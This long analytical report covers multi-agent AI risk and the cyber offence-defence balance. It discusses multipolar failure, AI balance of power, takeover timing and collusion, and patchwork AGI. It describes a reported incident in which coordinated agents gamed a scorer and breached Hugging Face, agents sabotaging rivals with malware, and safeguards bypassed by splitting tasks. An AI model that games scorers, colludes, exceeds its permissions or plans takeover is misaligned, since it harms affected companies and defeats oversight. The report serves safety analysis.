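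The report lists seven conditions that make failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, small faults may spread through a network, and competition may favour agents with undesirable habits. Agents may set off feedback loops as they adapt to one another, and they may be unable to make promises that others believe. A group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has, and the links between agents give attackers new ways in.

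One experiment in the report shows how small faults add up. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite the researchers checked whether it could still answer factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lowered that share by an average of only about 6 percent of its previous value, which a check on a single rewrite could easily miss.

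Combined abilities matter most for hacking. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that someone splits into steps and assigns to different models. Each model might pass its safety tests because its step looks harmless. Developers mostly test models one at a time, so their tests could miss a danger that appears only when the models work together. The example also weakens the idea that many AIs are safe as long as each is too limited to do serious damage alone.

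### Competition and multipolar failure

Competition between developers can make each of their systems less safe. A developer who fears falling behind has reason to spend less on safety and to keep going when pausing would be wiser. Forethought also describes an opposite effect, in which developers examine one another's systems and compete to look responsible. Regulation could limit the harm from racing even if the projects stay separate, and merging them might intensify the race with China, so it is unclear how much racing a single Western project would prevent.

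Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that competition could lead to human extinction without any one person or AI causing it. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and who walks in front matters little.

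In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster until they no longer need anything from companies that people run. They sell cheap goods to the public, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the automated companies no longer serve them, people are too dependent on these companies to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

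Critch retells the story with the steps in a different order. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate to keep up with the companies. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. He concludes that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

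In a second story, two countries each promise massive retaliation if their warning systems detect an attack. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the decision does not prevent this if they trust the false warning and follow their orders. More reliable equipment would make such a war less likely, but the threat of retaliation is also a cause.

Critics reply that the AIs in the story about companies must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI that truly served its company's owners would warn them about where things were heading and try to negotiate a way out. It would also work as hard to secure their food and air as to build another factory. Defenders of the story answer that alignment is a matter of degree and competition can erode it. A board that reviews every important decision will be slower than a rival that does not, so each board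 gives its AI more freedom, even if they would all prefer to keep the reviews. This is plausible, but the outcome then depends on whether the companies or their AIs can agree to slow down.

A reviewer of Critch's essay doubted another of its assumptions, that companies always adopt the most efficient methods. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may object to automation. Such delays would give governments more time to respond. The stories describe how competition could lead to disaster but give no estimate of how likely that is.

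If many AIs contribute to a harm, it can also be hard to decide who is responsible. Hammond and colleagues point out that courts often hold people liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. If neither an AI's developer nor its user could reasonably have expected the harm, neither may be liable, and courts have few past cases to guide them. With several AIs, a court may also have to divide the blame among their developers and users. Existing law has ways to do this once it is clear who is responsible for each AI, but until then, each company has less reason to pay for precautions. With a single AI, a court would still have to decide what the developer or user should have foreseen, but it wouldn't have to consider the developers and users of other AIs.

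## Whether many AIs would restrain one another or act together

One argument for preferring many AIs to one is that they might keep each other in check, as rival states sometimes do. If one AI tried to take control, the others would stand to lose, so they would have reason to block it or warn people. But the AIs might work together instead, and people would then face something like a single AI with the resources of all of them.

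### What a balance of power requires

An AI with harmful aims can threaten other AIs as well as people. For example, an AI that wants to turn all the world's resources into paperclips cannot succeed if another AI turns them into pencils. Each therefore has reason to watch the other, compete with it for money and computers, and report its misbehaviour. Reporting might also lead people to trust the AI that does it. To take control, an AI would have to deceive or defeat all its rivals as well as humanity.

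The argument holds only if the AIs have different aims, because AIs that want the same result have no reason to stop one another. They must also be comparable in strength. Suppose the strongest AI has 40 percent of all AI resources and three others have 20 percent each. The three together outmatch the strongest, but if one of them stays out, the sides are equal. If the strongest has 55 percent, even an alliance of all the others is weaker.

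The AIs must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. An AI that hides well could prepare for months without provoking a response. Finally, a defender must be able to respond in time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race model, an AI with even a tiny head start wins if an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence.

Even a stable balance of power among AIs might do little to protect people. AIs need electricity, so they would probably resist a rival's attack on the power grid, but they might not care if a rival poisoned a river. People would be safe only where the AIs needed the same things people do, or where some of the stronger AIs cared about people.

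### Whether an AI would wait or strike early

An AI that plans to take control can gather money and knowledge while it waits, but if new AIs keep appearing, it will also face more rivals. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity starts at 1 percent and doubles every year until success is certain. Meanwhile, the number of AIs that want control starts at one and grows by half each year. If all of them have an equal chance in the fight that follows, the first AI's overall chance of taking control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of contenders.

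With these numbers, the AI does best to wait about six and a half years. By then humanity is sure to lose, so waiting longer would only add rivals. About 15 AIs are competing for control at that point, so the first AI's overall chance is only about 7 percent.

Suppose instead that every year the number of rivals doubles while the AI's chance of defeating humanity grows by half. Its overall chance then falls every year from the initial 1 percent, so it does best to attack immediately. If most AIs were in this position, people would see a series of attacks that almost all failed. Those attacks would give plenty of warning, though even a failed attack could kill many people.

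The same pressure could exist inside one company. If a developer changes a model's aims slightly in each new version, the old version has reason to act before the new one replaces it. An AI might also try to delay rival AIs, for example by sabotaging other developers.

This reasoning assumes that every AI wants everything and will never accept a share. AIs with more modest aims would have less reason to attack anyone. They would also find it easier to form an alliance, which weakens the case that they would fight each other.

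### Bargains that leave people out

Two AIs that both want control could agree to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains later. Whether the agreement lasts depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Suppose each expects a payoff of 50 if both keep the agreement and 20 if both attack each other. If only one attacks, it gets 60 and its victim gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma: attacking is better for each AI whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 20 each.

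A small change to the numbers can make the alliance stable. If a surprise attack gains the attacker only 40, an AI that expects its partner to keep the agreement does best to keep it too. Anything that reduces the gain from betrayal, such as good defences or a third AI that would punish the attacker, has the same effect. Sceptics of AI alliances point out that a third AI strong enough to punish a betrayal might prefer to destroy both partners. They also expect the AIs to gain power at different speeds, which would give the slower ones reason to attack before they fall too far behind.

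Those who expect the AIs to reach a bargain reply that advanced AIs may have ways to trust each other that people lack. They might inspect each other's code, or jointly build a system that pursues a compromise between their aims. People could not take part in such a deal if they were unable to check the code. AIs that are real rivals could still agree to exclude people, just as European empires that fought one another for centuries often left their indigenous allies out of peace settlements.

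Reaching such a bargain would be risky while people were still in control. An AI that proposed a conspiracy would have to reveal itself to others that might report it, much as someone planning a coup has to approach officers who may be loyal. If each of 20 AIs had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting the plan, it would have only a 12 percent chance of going unreported. But if all 20 shared the same inclinations, they might all report it or all stay silent. Reporting would bring the AIs little benefit once they no longer depended on people.

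People could try to make cooperating with humans more attractive to AIs. The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that, by default, humans and misaligned AIs will be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. It proposes giving AIs certain legal rights to change those incentives. An AI that expects to benefit from long-term dealings with people would have more to lose from a war. But if AIs keep getting stronger, they may later have no reason to honour the arrangement.

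Even if every AI obeys its owner, a balance of power depends on how the owners behave. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could probably survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent AIs, but it limits this conclusion to small numbers. Each additional owner might start a war. A balance needs at least two strong parties, but adding more does not always make it safer.

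### When one model has many copies

AIs need different aims to balance one another, and they may not have them if most are copies of a few models. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. By one simplified estimate, the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level abilities could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

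If those copies worked together against people, they could be dangerous even if none of them were more intelligent than a skilled human. They could earn money, buy more computers, and research how to run more copies at lower cost. If people tried to switch off their computers, the copies could persuade or pay other people to run computers for them, or secretly work for themselves on machines that appeared to be doing ordinary business. On this argument, the danger depends on the combined strength of the AIs that are willing to cooperate, so a balance of power among companies or governments is little help if their AIs all work together.

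The argument assumes that the copies coordinate against people and addresses only whether they would succeed. Copies do have some advantages in working together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that digital agents can exchange information very quickly and that those built on one model may differ less in their aims. One coordinator can also communicate with all of them directly, without the layers of management of a large human organisation. Copies may also go wrong together, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes this as no longer a conjecture for agents that share a model.

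However, copies do not always cooperate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several agents based on its Claude models to convert the same software to different programming languages, so they could not all succeed. The agents tried to stop one another and shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. They did restrain one another, but by means that would be dangerous on a real network. The experiment suggests that copies can become rivals when given conflicting instructions, even over something as minor as a programming language.

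### Patchwork AGI

Agents that are not copies could also combine into something more capable than any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it but have different skills and tools and can pass work to one another.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent takes charge and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first then combines the results into a summary. The group can produce a report that no member could have produced alone. The researchers argue that a network with enough agents and a wide enough range of skills might do everything that a general intelligence can.

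They expect development to go in this direction for economic reasons. Using the most advanced model for every task is expensive, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and software that assigns each task to a suitable one. Common standards for how agents communicate make this easier. If connecting agents stays costly, the network will remain sparse and general abilities will take longer to emerge.

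The case for expecting a patchwork first has weakened since they wrote. They argued that individual models had too many gaps in their abilities, and noted that most could not complete software tasks that would take a person more than about three hours. Single models have since finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But a more capable model can also be better at coordinating with others, so progress in single models doesn't rule out a patchwork.

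A patchwork AGI might be hard to recognise because there would be no single system to test. It could develop gradually as skills accumulated, or suddenly when someone introduced better software for coordinating agents. It might develop without a central coordinator if agents could find one another and buy the skills they needed. Some members could be people who did narrow jobs or physical work while the agents set the goals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

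This possibility is a problem for the balance-of-power argument. The agents could belong to competing companies and each be too weak to threaten anyone, yet the network could behave like one powerful AI. Rivals would miss the danger because they would be looking for a single strong system.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards. The first is a controlled market where agents trade, separated from the open internet and critical infrastructure. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and might have to deposit money that it would lose if it behaved badly. Agents would pay a tax on activity that harmed others, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity rose suddenly. The second layer is a set of minimum standards for each agent, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop it. The third is human and automated monitoring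 of the whole network, and the fourth is outside rules on liability, insurance and concentrations of power.

Several layers of protection are much less effective if one cause can defeat them all, as with correlated failures among AIs. A group of agents could defeat every layer by gaining control of the market's central systems. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, and warn that powerful people could capture the same systems.

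They also think many agents might be easier to govern than one AGI, because regulators can observe dealings between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. This advantage depends on the agents using channels that people can see. The market would need some contact with the outside world to be useful, and every such contact is a possible way around the controls.

### The attack on Hugging Face

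In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how this happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

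OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises and intended each to work alone. According to Anderson, it had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these exercises. The isolation failed, and about 1,200 agents began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

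The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed because of unintended faults. They tried to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. A trick that fooled the scorer once might work for all of them, so agents with different exercises had a common interest.

The agents organised quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One agent became a leading coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents claimed particular jobs, asked others to wait and vetoed plans. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might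 help the rest.

The agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead. Still, Wijk and colleagues judge that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

That judgment is hard to test with a controlled comparison. Anderson reports that in Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents found about as many vulnerabilities as single agents that processed the same total amount of text. Groups may have a larger advantage in a real attack, because they can do more before defenders respond and can combine discoveries that separate agents would not have shared.

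The attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly on 11 July, and over 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined it. By early the next day, they had gained access to several private database records and private collections of code. Many agents then stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents were trying to learn how to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but according to the investigators, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

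Wijk and colleagues inferred this motive from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. They had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 25 had received a direct assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. A model's written reasoning also may not fully explain why it acts.

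A few agents showed restraint. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen access. A third asked the group whether to email a researcher for private data, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their instructions and joined anyway. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part.

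The investigators found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered doing so. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been less than 0.1 percent. Either the agents were much less likely to report than that, or their decisions were strongly correlated. Some of the agents that considered alerting a human saw no easy way to reach one, so the incident does not show what they would have done if they had had a reporting button.

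### What the investigation could establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 agent records, many of them extremely long. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model gave a misleading account. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, so it may have made the attackers seem better organised or better intentioned than they were.

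The records were incomplete, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them. OpenAI set the period investigated and agreed the seven questions with the investigators, adding one itself. It could also remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They did not study how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

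The incident suggests that separate tasks are not enough to make agents check one another. These agents started with different exercises and no plan to cooperate, yet most of those that discovered the attack joined it. The balance-of-power argument treats agents' ability to see each other's misconduct as a safeguard, but in this case seeing it encouraged some of them to take part.

It is much weaker evidence about AIs from competing developers. About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they were willing to follow others. An agent from another developer might have had different habits, but none was present.

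The agents also had little reason to oppose each other. One agent's success didn't reduce another's score, and none received a reward for catching cheats. Most had found the message board while looking for a way to cheat, so they were probably more willing to join than a random sample of agents. A better test of the balance-of-power argument would put models from rival developers in the same environment, give them conflicting goals, and make it easy for them to report one another.

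### When safe agents form an unsafe group

Anderson's broader lesson from the incident is that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have. Even if a developer showed that each agent obeys a request to stop, reveals what it is doing and cannot cause serious harm alone, the group could still fail on all three points.

An office might have two agents, one that can read confidential customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another that can send messages outside but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can if the first passes them to the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that this kind of failure is possible. Its smallest case has three capabilities, and having the first two together provides the third, which is forbidden. If each agent has only one of the first two, testing them separately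 won't find the forbidden capability, but the pair has it. A diagram that shows only what each capability leads to on its own would not show the danger.

Checking what the agents can do together would solve the problem in the office example. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a harder case in which two agents are each safe whatever input they receive, but become unsafe when they can send each other messages. Both papers prove that such groups are possible, but neither estimates how common they are among the agents that companies use.

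A similar problem affects shutdown. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) uses game theory to show that individually corrigible agents can become incorrigible as a group once each considers what the others will do. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this.

Criminals and spies can exploit the same gap on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Anderson explains that the group got past Anthropic's safeguards by dividing the work among several Claude agents so that each part looked harmless. Hammond and colleagues had warned of this danger earlier in the year. All the agents served one human user, so the case shows that checks on single agents can fail, but not that agents will conspire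 on their own.

Anderson also suspects that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent with a modest goal can often succeed alone, so it has less reason to recruit others. The attack on Hugging Face gives mixed support for this. Agents sought help when they were stuck, but they remained focused on passing their exercises throughout the attack and showed no sign of adopting a larger aim.

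Developers can test groups of agents as well as individual ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this even when every member has passed its own safety tests. But the number of possible groups grows quickly. Ten agents can form 120 groups of three, and a hundred agents can form 161,700. Developers would have to concentrate on the combinations that people are likely to use or that would have the most dangerous abilities.

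They can also choose monitors that are less likely to join in. Anderson recommends that the AI watching a group always be a different model from the ones it watches, ideally from a different model family. This applies a balance of power on a small scale, with people choosing the rivals and assigning one to report on the others. The monitor could still fail along with the group if the same arguments for misbehaving work on it.

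## How attackers and defenders compete to find the same flaws

Attackers and defenders often search the same software for flaws. If a defender finds and fixes a flaw, the attacker can no longer use it. A flaw that only the attacker has found is a zero-day. The number of zero-days an attacker holds therefore depends on how many flaws each side finds and how many of those flaws both sides find.

### Counting the flaws that only the attacker finds

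Suppose a program has V flaws. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability d. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is a × (1 − d). The attacker can therefore expect to hold this many usable flaws:

V·a·(1 − d)

The table applies the formula to a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides search equally well.

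| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of those, flaws the defender also finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2 or 3 | about 48 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | 980 | about 10 |

When each side finds 5 percent of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so almost everything the attacker finds stays unfixed. As both sides improve equally, the attacker's stock of unfixed flaws grows until each side finds half of all flaws. After that it shrinks, because the defender has fixed most of what the attacker discovers.

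The effect is larger when only one side improves. If both sides start by finding 50 percent of the flaws and only the attacker improves to 90 percent, its stock of flaws the defender has missed grows from 250 to 450. If only the defender improves to 90 percent, that stock falls to 50.

If the defender doesn't search at all, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, and its stock of flaws never starts to shrink. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many companies are close to this position. The largest technology companies search their own code intensively, and their customers benefit. But many of those customers also run software they wrote themselves and invest little in protecting it. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 19 percent of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

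Murphy and Stone think such companies have escaped many attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes searching for flaws take much less effort, attackers may start searching programs that were never worth their time. For those programs, the first row of the table may be inaccurate about the present, and the last row may be unreliable as a forecast.

### How spending changes the balance

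The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. Military scholars have often expressed it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is three to one. A fixed ratio assumes the balance stays the same when both sides double their budgets.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) drop that assumption. They measure each side's effort by the number of flaws it can expect to find, and get the same formula as above. They call the pattern in the table "offensive-then-defensive scaling" because growing investment on both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

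The formula also implies that an attacker must find 1 / (1 − d) flaws to expect one usable flaw. That is two if the defender has fixed half of them, ten if the defender has fixed 90 percent, and 100 if the defender has fixed 99 percent. Each further gain is more valuable as the defender approaches complete coverage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to walling a border. A wall along half the border is of little use because an invader can go around it, so a complete wall is far more than twice as good. France did not extend its Maginot Line to cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

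Missile defence probably works differently. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. If the attacker fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, ten get through. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the ship cannot put enough interceptors in the air to block every missile.

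Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that make software more like the wall. The defender can cover every point of attack, a covered point is useless to the attacker, the attacker can find gaps until every point is covered, and an attack that fails at every point fails as a whole. A patched flaw becomes useless to attackers only once users have installed the patch, which can take a long time. It is harder to judge whether defenders can ever cover every point.

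### From sparse to dense search

Until recently, people had closely examined only a small part of most software, because looking for flaws took skilled labour and there was far too much code for either side to read. This is sparse search, shown in the top row of the table. Dense search begins when both sides can examine nearly everything.

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of the flaws in software, defenders gain little from finding more. Rescorla argued this in 2005, claiming that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender. If defenders find 10 percent of the flaws instead of 5, they remove only about another 5 percent of the flaws attackers have found. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its public fix and use it against anyone who has not updated.

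Rescorla's claim depends on how often different people discover the same flaw. The most sophisticated study Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of, published by the research organisation RAND in 2017, supported the claim but did not settle it. In the formula, the rediscovery rate is the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender also finds, which equals d if the two searches are independent. A low rate means that most zero-days stay secret for some time.

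Studies from that period reflect the tools people then had for finding flaws. If AI has moved both sides towards dense search, rediscovery should be much more common now than it was in those studies. The studies are therefore better evidence that search used to be sparse than that defensive search is futile.

Earlier automated tools did not search all software thoroughly. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program large numbers of varied inputs to try to make it fail, but someone has to set it up for each part of the program. Much important software has received little fuzzing, and some kinds of flaw can't be found this way. AI models that read code need less setup, so defenders can use them to check far more of it.

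Dense search also costs money, and defenders may need to spend more on it than attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, lists the growing cost of running the most capable models among the developments that may favour attackers. Suppose a program has 1,000 parts with one flaw in each, and searching a part costs $1,000 and finds its flaw 90 percent of the time. A defender pays $1 million to search every part. An attacker who spends $10,000 searching ten parts finds nine flaws on average. The defender will have missed about one of those nine, so the attacker may still have a way in even though the defender spent 100 times as much.

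That calculation exaggerates the attacker's advantage if many organisations use the same program, because they can share the cost of defending it and all benefit from the fixes. It also assumes that the attacker's search is independent of the defender's.

### When both sides find the same flaws

If both sides run the same AI model on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Correlation of this kind helps the defender, because an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that the defender has already fixed. If the two searches are equally good and their results have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho, here between 0 for independent searches and 1 for identical ones), the attacker's stock becomes:

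V·a·(1 − a)·(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.8 cuts every figure in the last column of the first table by four-fifths. The peak falls from 250 usable flaws to 50, and the figure at 90 percent falls from 90 to 18.

The two sides' findings would be somewhat correlated even if they used different tools, since some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose each side finds 90 percent of 500 easy flaws and 10 percent of 500 hard ones. Each finds half the flaws overall, but the attacker finds only 90 that the defender misses, instead of the 250 expected if all the flaws were equally easy to find.

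Garfinkel and Dafoe expected highly optimised search tools to find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. They thought the short-term effect of automation was unclear, because greater search power would help attackers at first but more overlap in discoveries would help defenders.

Attackers can try to avoid the overlap. They already look for flaws in parts of programs they know defenders have not fuzzed. With AI, they could also choose a different model, give it unusual instructions or search code that defenders have neglected. Even two runs of the same model can take different paths through a large program. Defenders therefore benefit most from a shared model when they search the same code at least as thoroughly as attackers do.

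How much the two sides' discoveries overlap also determines whether a weak attacker can succeed against a strong defender. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a defending AI that finds a million vulnerabilities and attack techniques, and a weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker is likely to have something the defender missed. With two million items in the pool, about 500 of the attacker's thousand would still work. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, none would work, and the attacker would need an AI as capable as the defender's.

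Overlap can also help people estimate how many flaws a program contains. Suppose one search finds 600 flaws, another finds 500, and 300 appear in both lists. The second search found half of the flaws on the first list. If it also found half of all the flaws, the program has 1,000.

This estimate is too low when the searches are correlated. In the example with easy and hard flaws, each search finds 500 flaws and they share 410. The same calculation gives about 610 flaws, although the program has 1,000. A company that runs one model twice and gets nearly the same list could wrongly conclude that its code is almost clean.

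### Whether the flaws run out

The case for an eventual defensive advantage depends on V, the number of flaws in a program, being limited. In a finished program that number is finite, but it can be very large. Vulnerabilities multiply with a system's size and complexity, according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center that describes a similar race. When there are many, defenders are unlikely to find every one before an attacker does.

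The last flaws take the longest to remove, but Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing will eventually protect a finite system completely under three conditions. Every remaining weakness must keep some minimum chance of discovery in each round, repairs must work, and later updates must not undo them. If there are N weaknesses, each with at least a chance ε of discovery per round, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

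With 1,000 weaknesses and a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round of testing, defenders remove about half of them in 14 rounds but need about 225 rounds to be 99 percent sure that none remain. Removing them all can therefore take a long time, during which an attacker may find one of the last few.

Defenders can eliminate weaknesses faster when each repair removes a whole family of them. Suppose each test picks one of 1,000 weaknesses at random, including those already repaired. Repairing all of them one at a time takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the weaknesses belong to 100 equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 520.

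Most programs also change while people are searching them. Suppose a program gains 100 new flaws a year, and each year the defender finds a fixed share, d, of all the flaws present. The number that survive each year's search settles at 100(1 − d) / d. That is 100 if the defender finds half of them, about 11 at 90 percent and about one at 99 percent, so a good enough search keeps the number small even though new flaws keep arriving.

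Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code defenders must protect, and some of that code may be harder for people to understand. If new flaws appeared twice as fast, a defender who finds 90 percent of flaws each year would have to find about 95 percent to keep the number of surviving flaws at 11. Faster programming would not necessarily create more flaws, though, because AI might write safer code or help repair old code.

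Searching software before release also means that attackers never get a chance to use the flaws it removes. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before releasing the affected version. If this became routine, each new version would start with fewer flaws, and the main danger would come from software already in use.

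Repairs can introduce flaws of their own, as Murphy and Stone also point out. This alone would keep defenders from catching up only if the average repair added at least one new flaw. If one repair in ten adds a flaw, removing 1,000 flaws takes about 1,111 repairs.

It is much less certain whether stronger models will reveal deeper kinds of flaws. One analyst who reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview guesses that the model, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is right, at most 30 percent are left, so no later model can find as many old severe flaws in the same code.

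The guess rests on two observations. First, nobody had carefully searched most of this code before, so many of the discoveries were easy ones that an earlier model might also have made. Second, severe flaws are often easy to recognise when someone looking for flaws reads the right lines, even if they are hard to exploit. For example, a program may pass a stranger's text straight to its database as a command.

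Some flaws are harder to see, such as when a program keeps using memory after releasing it, or fails only when two operations happen in a particular order. Weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, the rules systems follow to communicate securely, can also be subtle. The opposing view is that each generation of models will find more of these subtle flaws, and perhaps kinds of flaw that nobody looks for today.

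Suppose defenders have fixed 750 of the 1,000 flaws that current models can recognise, and a new model can recognise another 1,000. The share they have fixed drops from 75 percent to 37.5 percent, back to a level where equal improvement on both sides helps attackers. Who gets the new model first would matter a great deal, because defenders with a head start could search again before attackers did.

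There is no strong evidence for either view yet. Nobody knows how many flaws the reviewed code originally contained, so the figure of 70 to 80 percent is an informed guess. The large number of flaws AI has found recently fits both views. A better test would be to run each new model on code the previous model had already searched. If the number of newly found severe flaws kept falling, that would suggest they are running out.

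### When one flaw is left

A defender can find nearly every flaw and still be open to attack, because an attacker may need only one of those that remain. If both sides find 99.9 percent of 1,000 flaws, the attacker has one usable flaw on average and a 63 percent chance of having at least one. Both sides would have to reach 99.99 percent for that chance to fall below 10 percent.

An attack often needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. If an attacker must get through three separate layers of defence, and has a 63 percent chance of having a usable flaw in any given layer, its chance of getting through all three is only 25 percent. Extra layers help less if one flaw affects them all.

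Lohn adds that an attacker may face a deadline as well as the risk of alerting the defender. Sometimes a defender only has to delay an attack until it no longer matters, for instance until a crisis is over. An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may also have to break in again each time the defender discovers the intrusion.

### When the defender invests first

Defenders may never find every flaw, so they have to decide how much searching is enough. Majumdar and Chavan model this decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender first decides how much to invest in finding weaknesses and in repairing the damage after a break-in. The attacker then decides how hard to search.

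The two sides race to find a weakness. If the attacker finds weaknesses at rate x and the defender at rate m, the attacker wins with probability x / (x + m). After a break-in, the defender repairs the system at rate μ (the Greek letter mu), so the attacker keeps its access for an average time of 1/μ. The attacker gains v for each unit of time it has access, and pays c for each unit of search rate, whether or not it wins. Its expected profit is:

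(v/μ) × x/(x + m) − c·x

A small first effort brings in about v/(m·μ) per unit and costs c. Each further unit brings in less. If even the first unit isn't worth its cost, the attacker does best not to search at all. The defender therefore deters the attack when:

m·μ ≥ v/c

In the table, v is 4, c is 1, and the attacker chooses its most profitable level of effort. The last column averages over all opportunities, including those the defender finds first.

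| Defender's discovery rate | Defender's repair rate | Chance of a break-in | Average time the attacker has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

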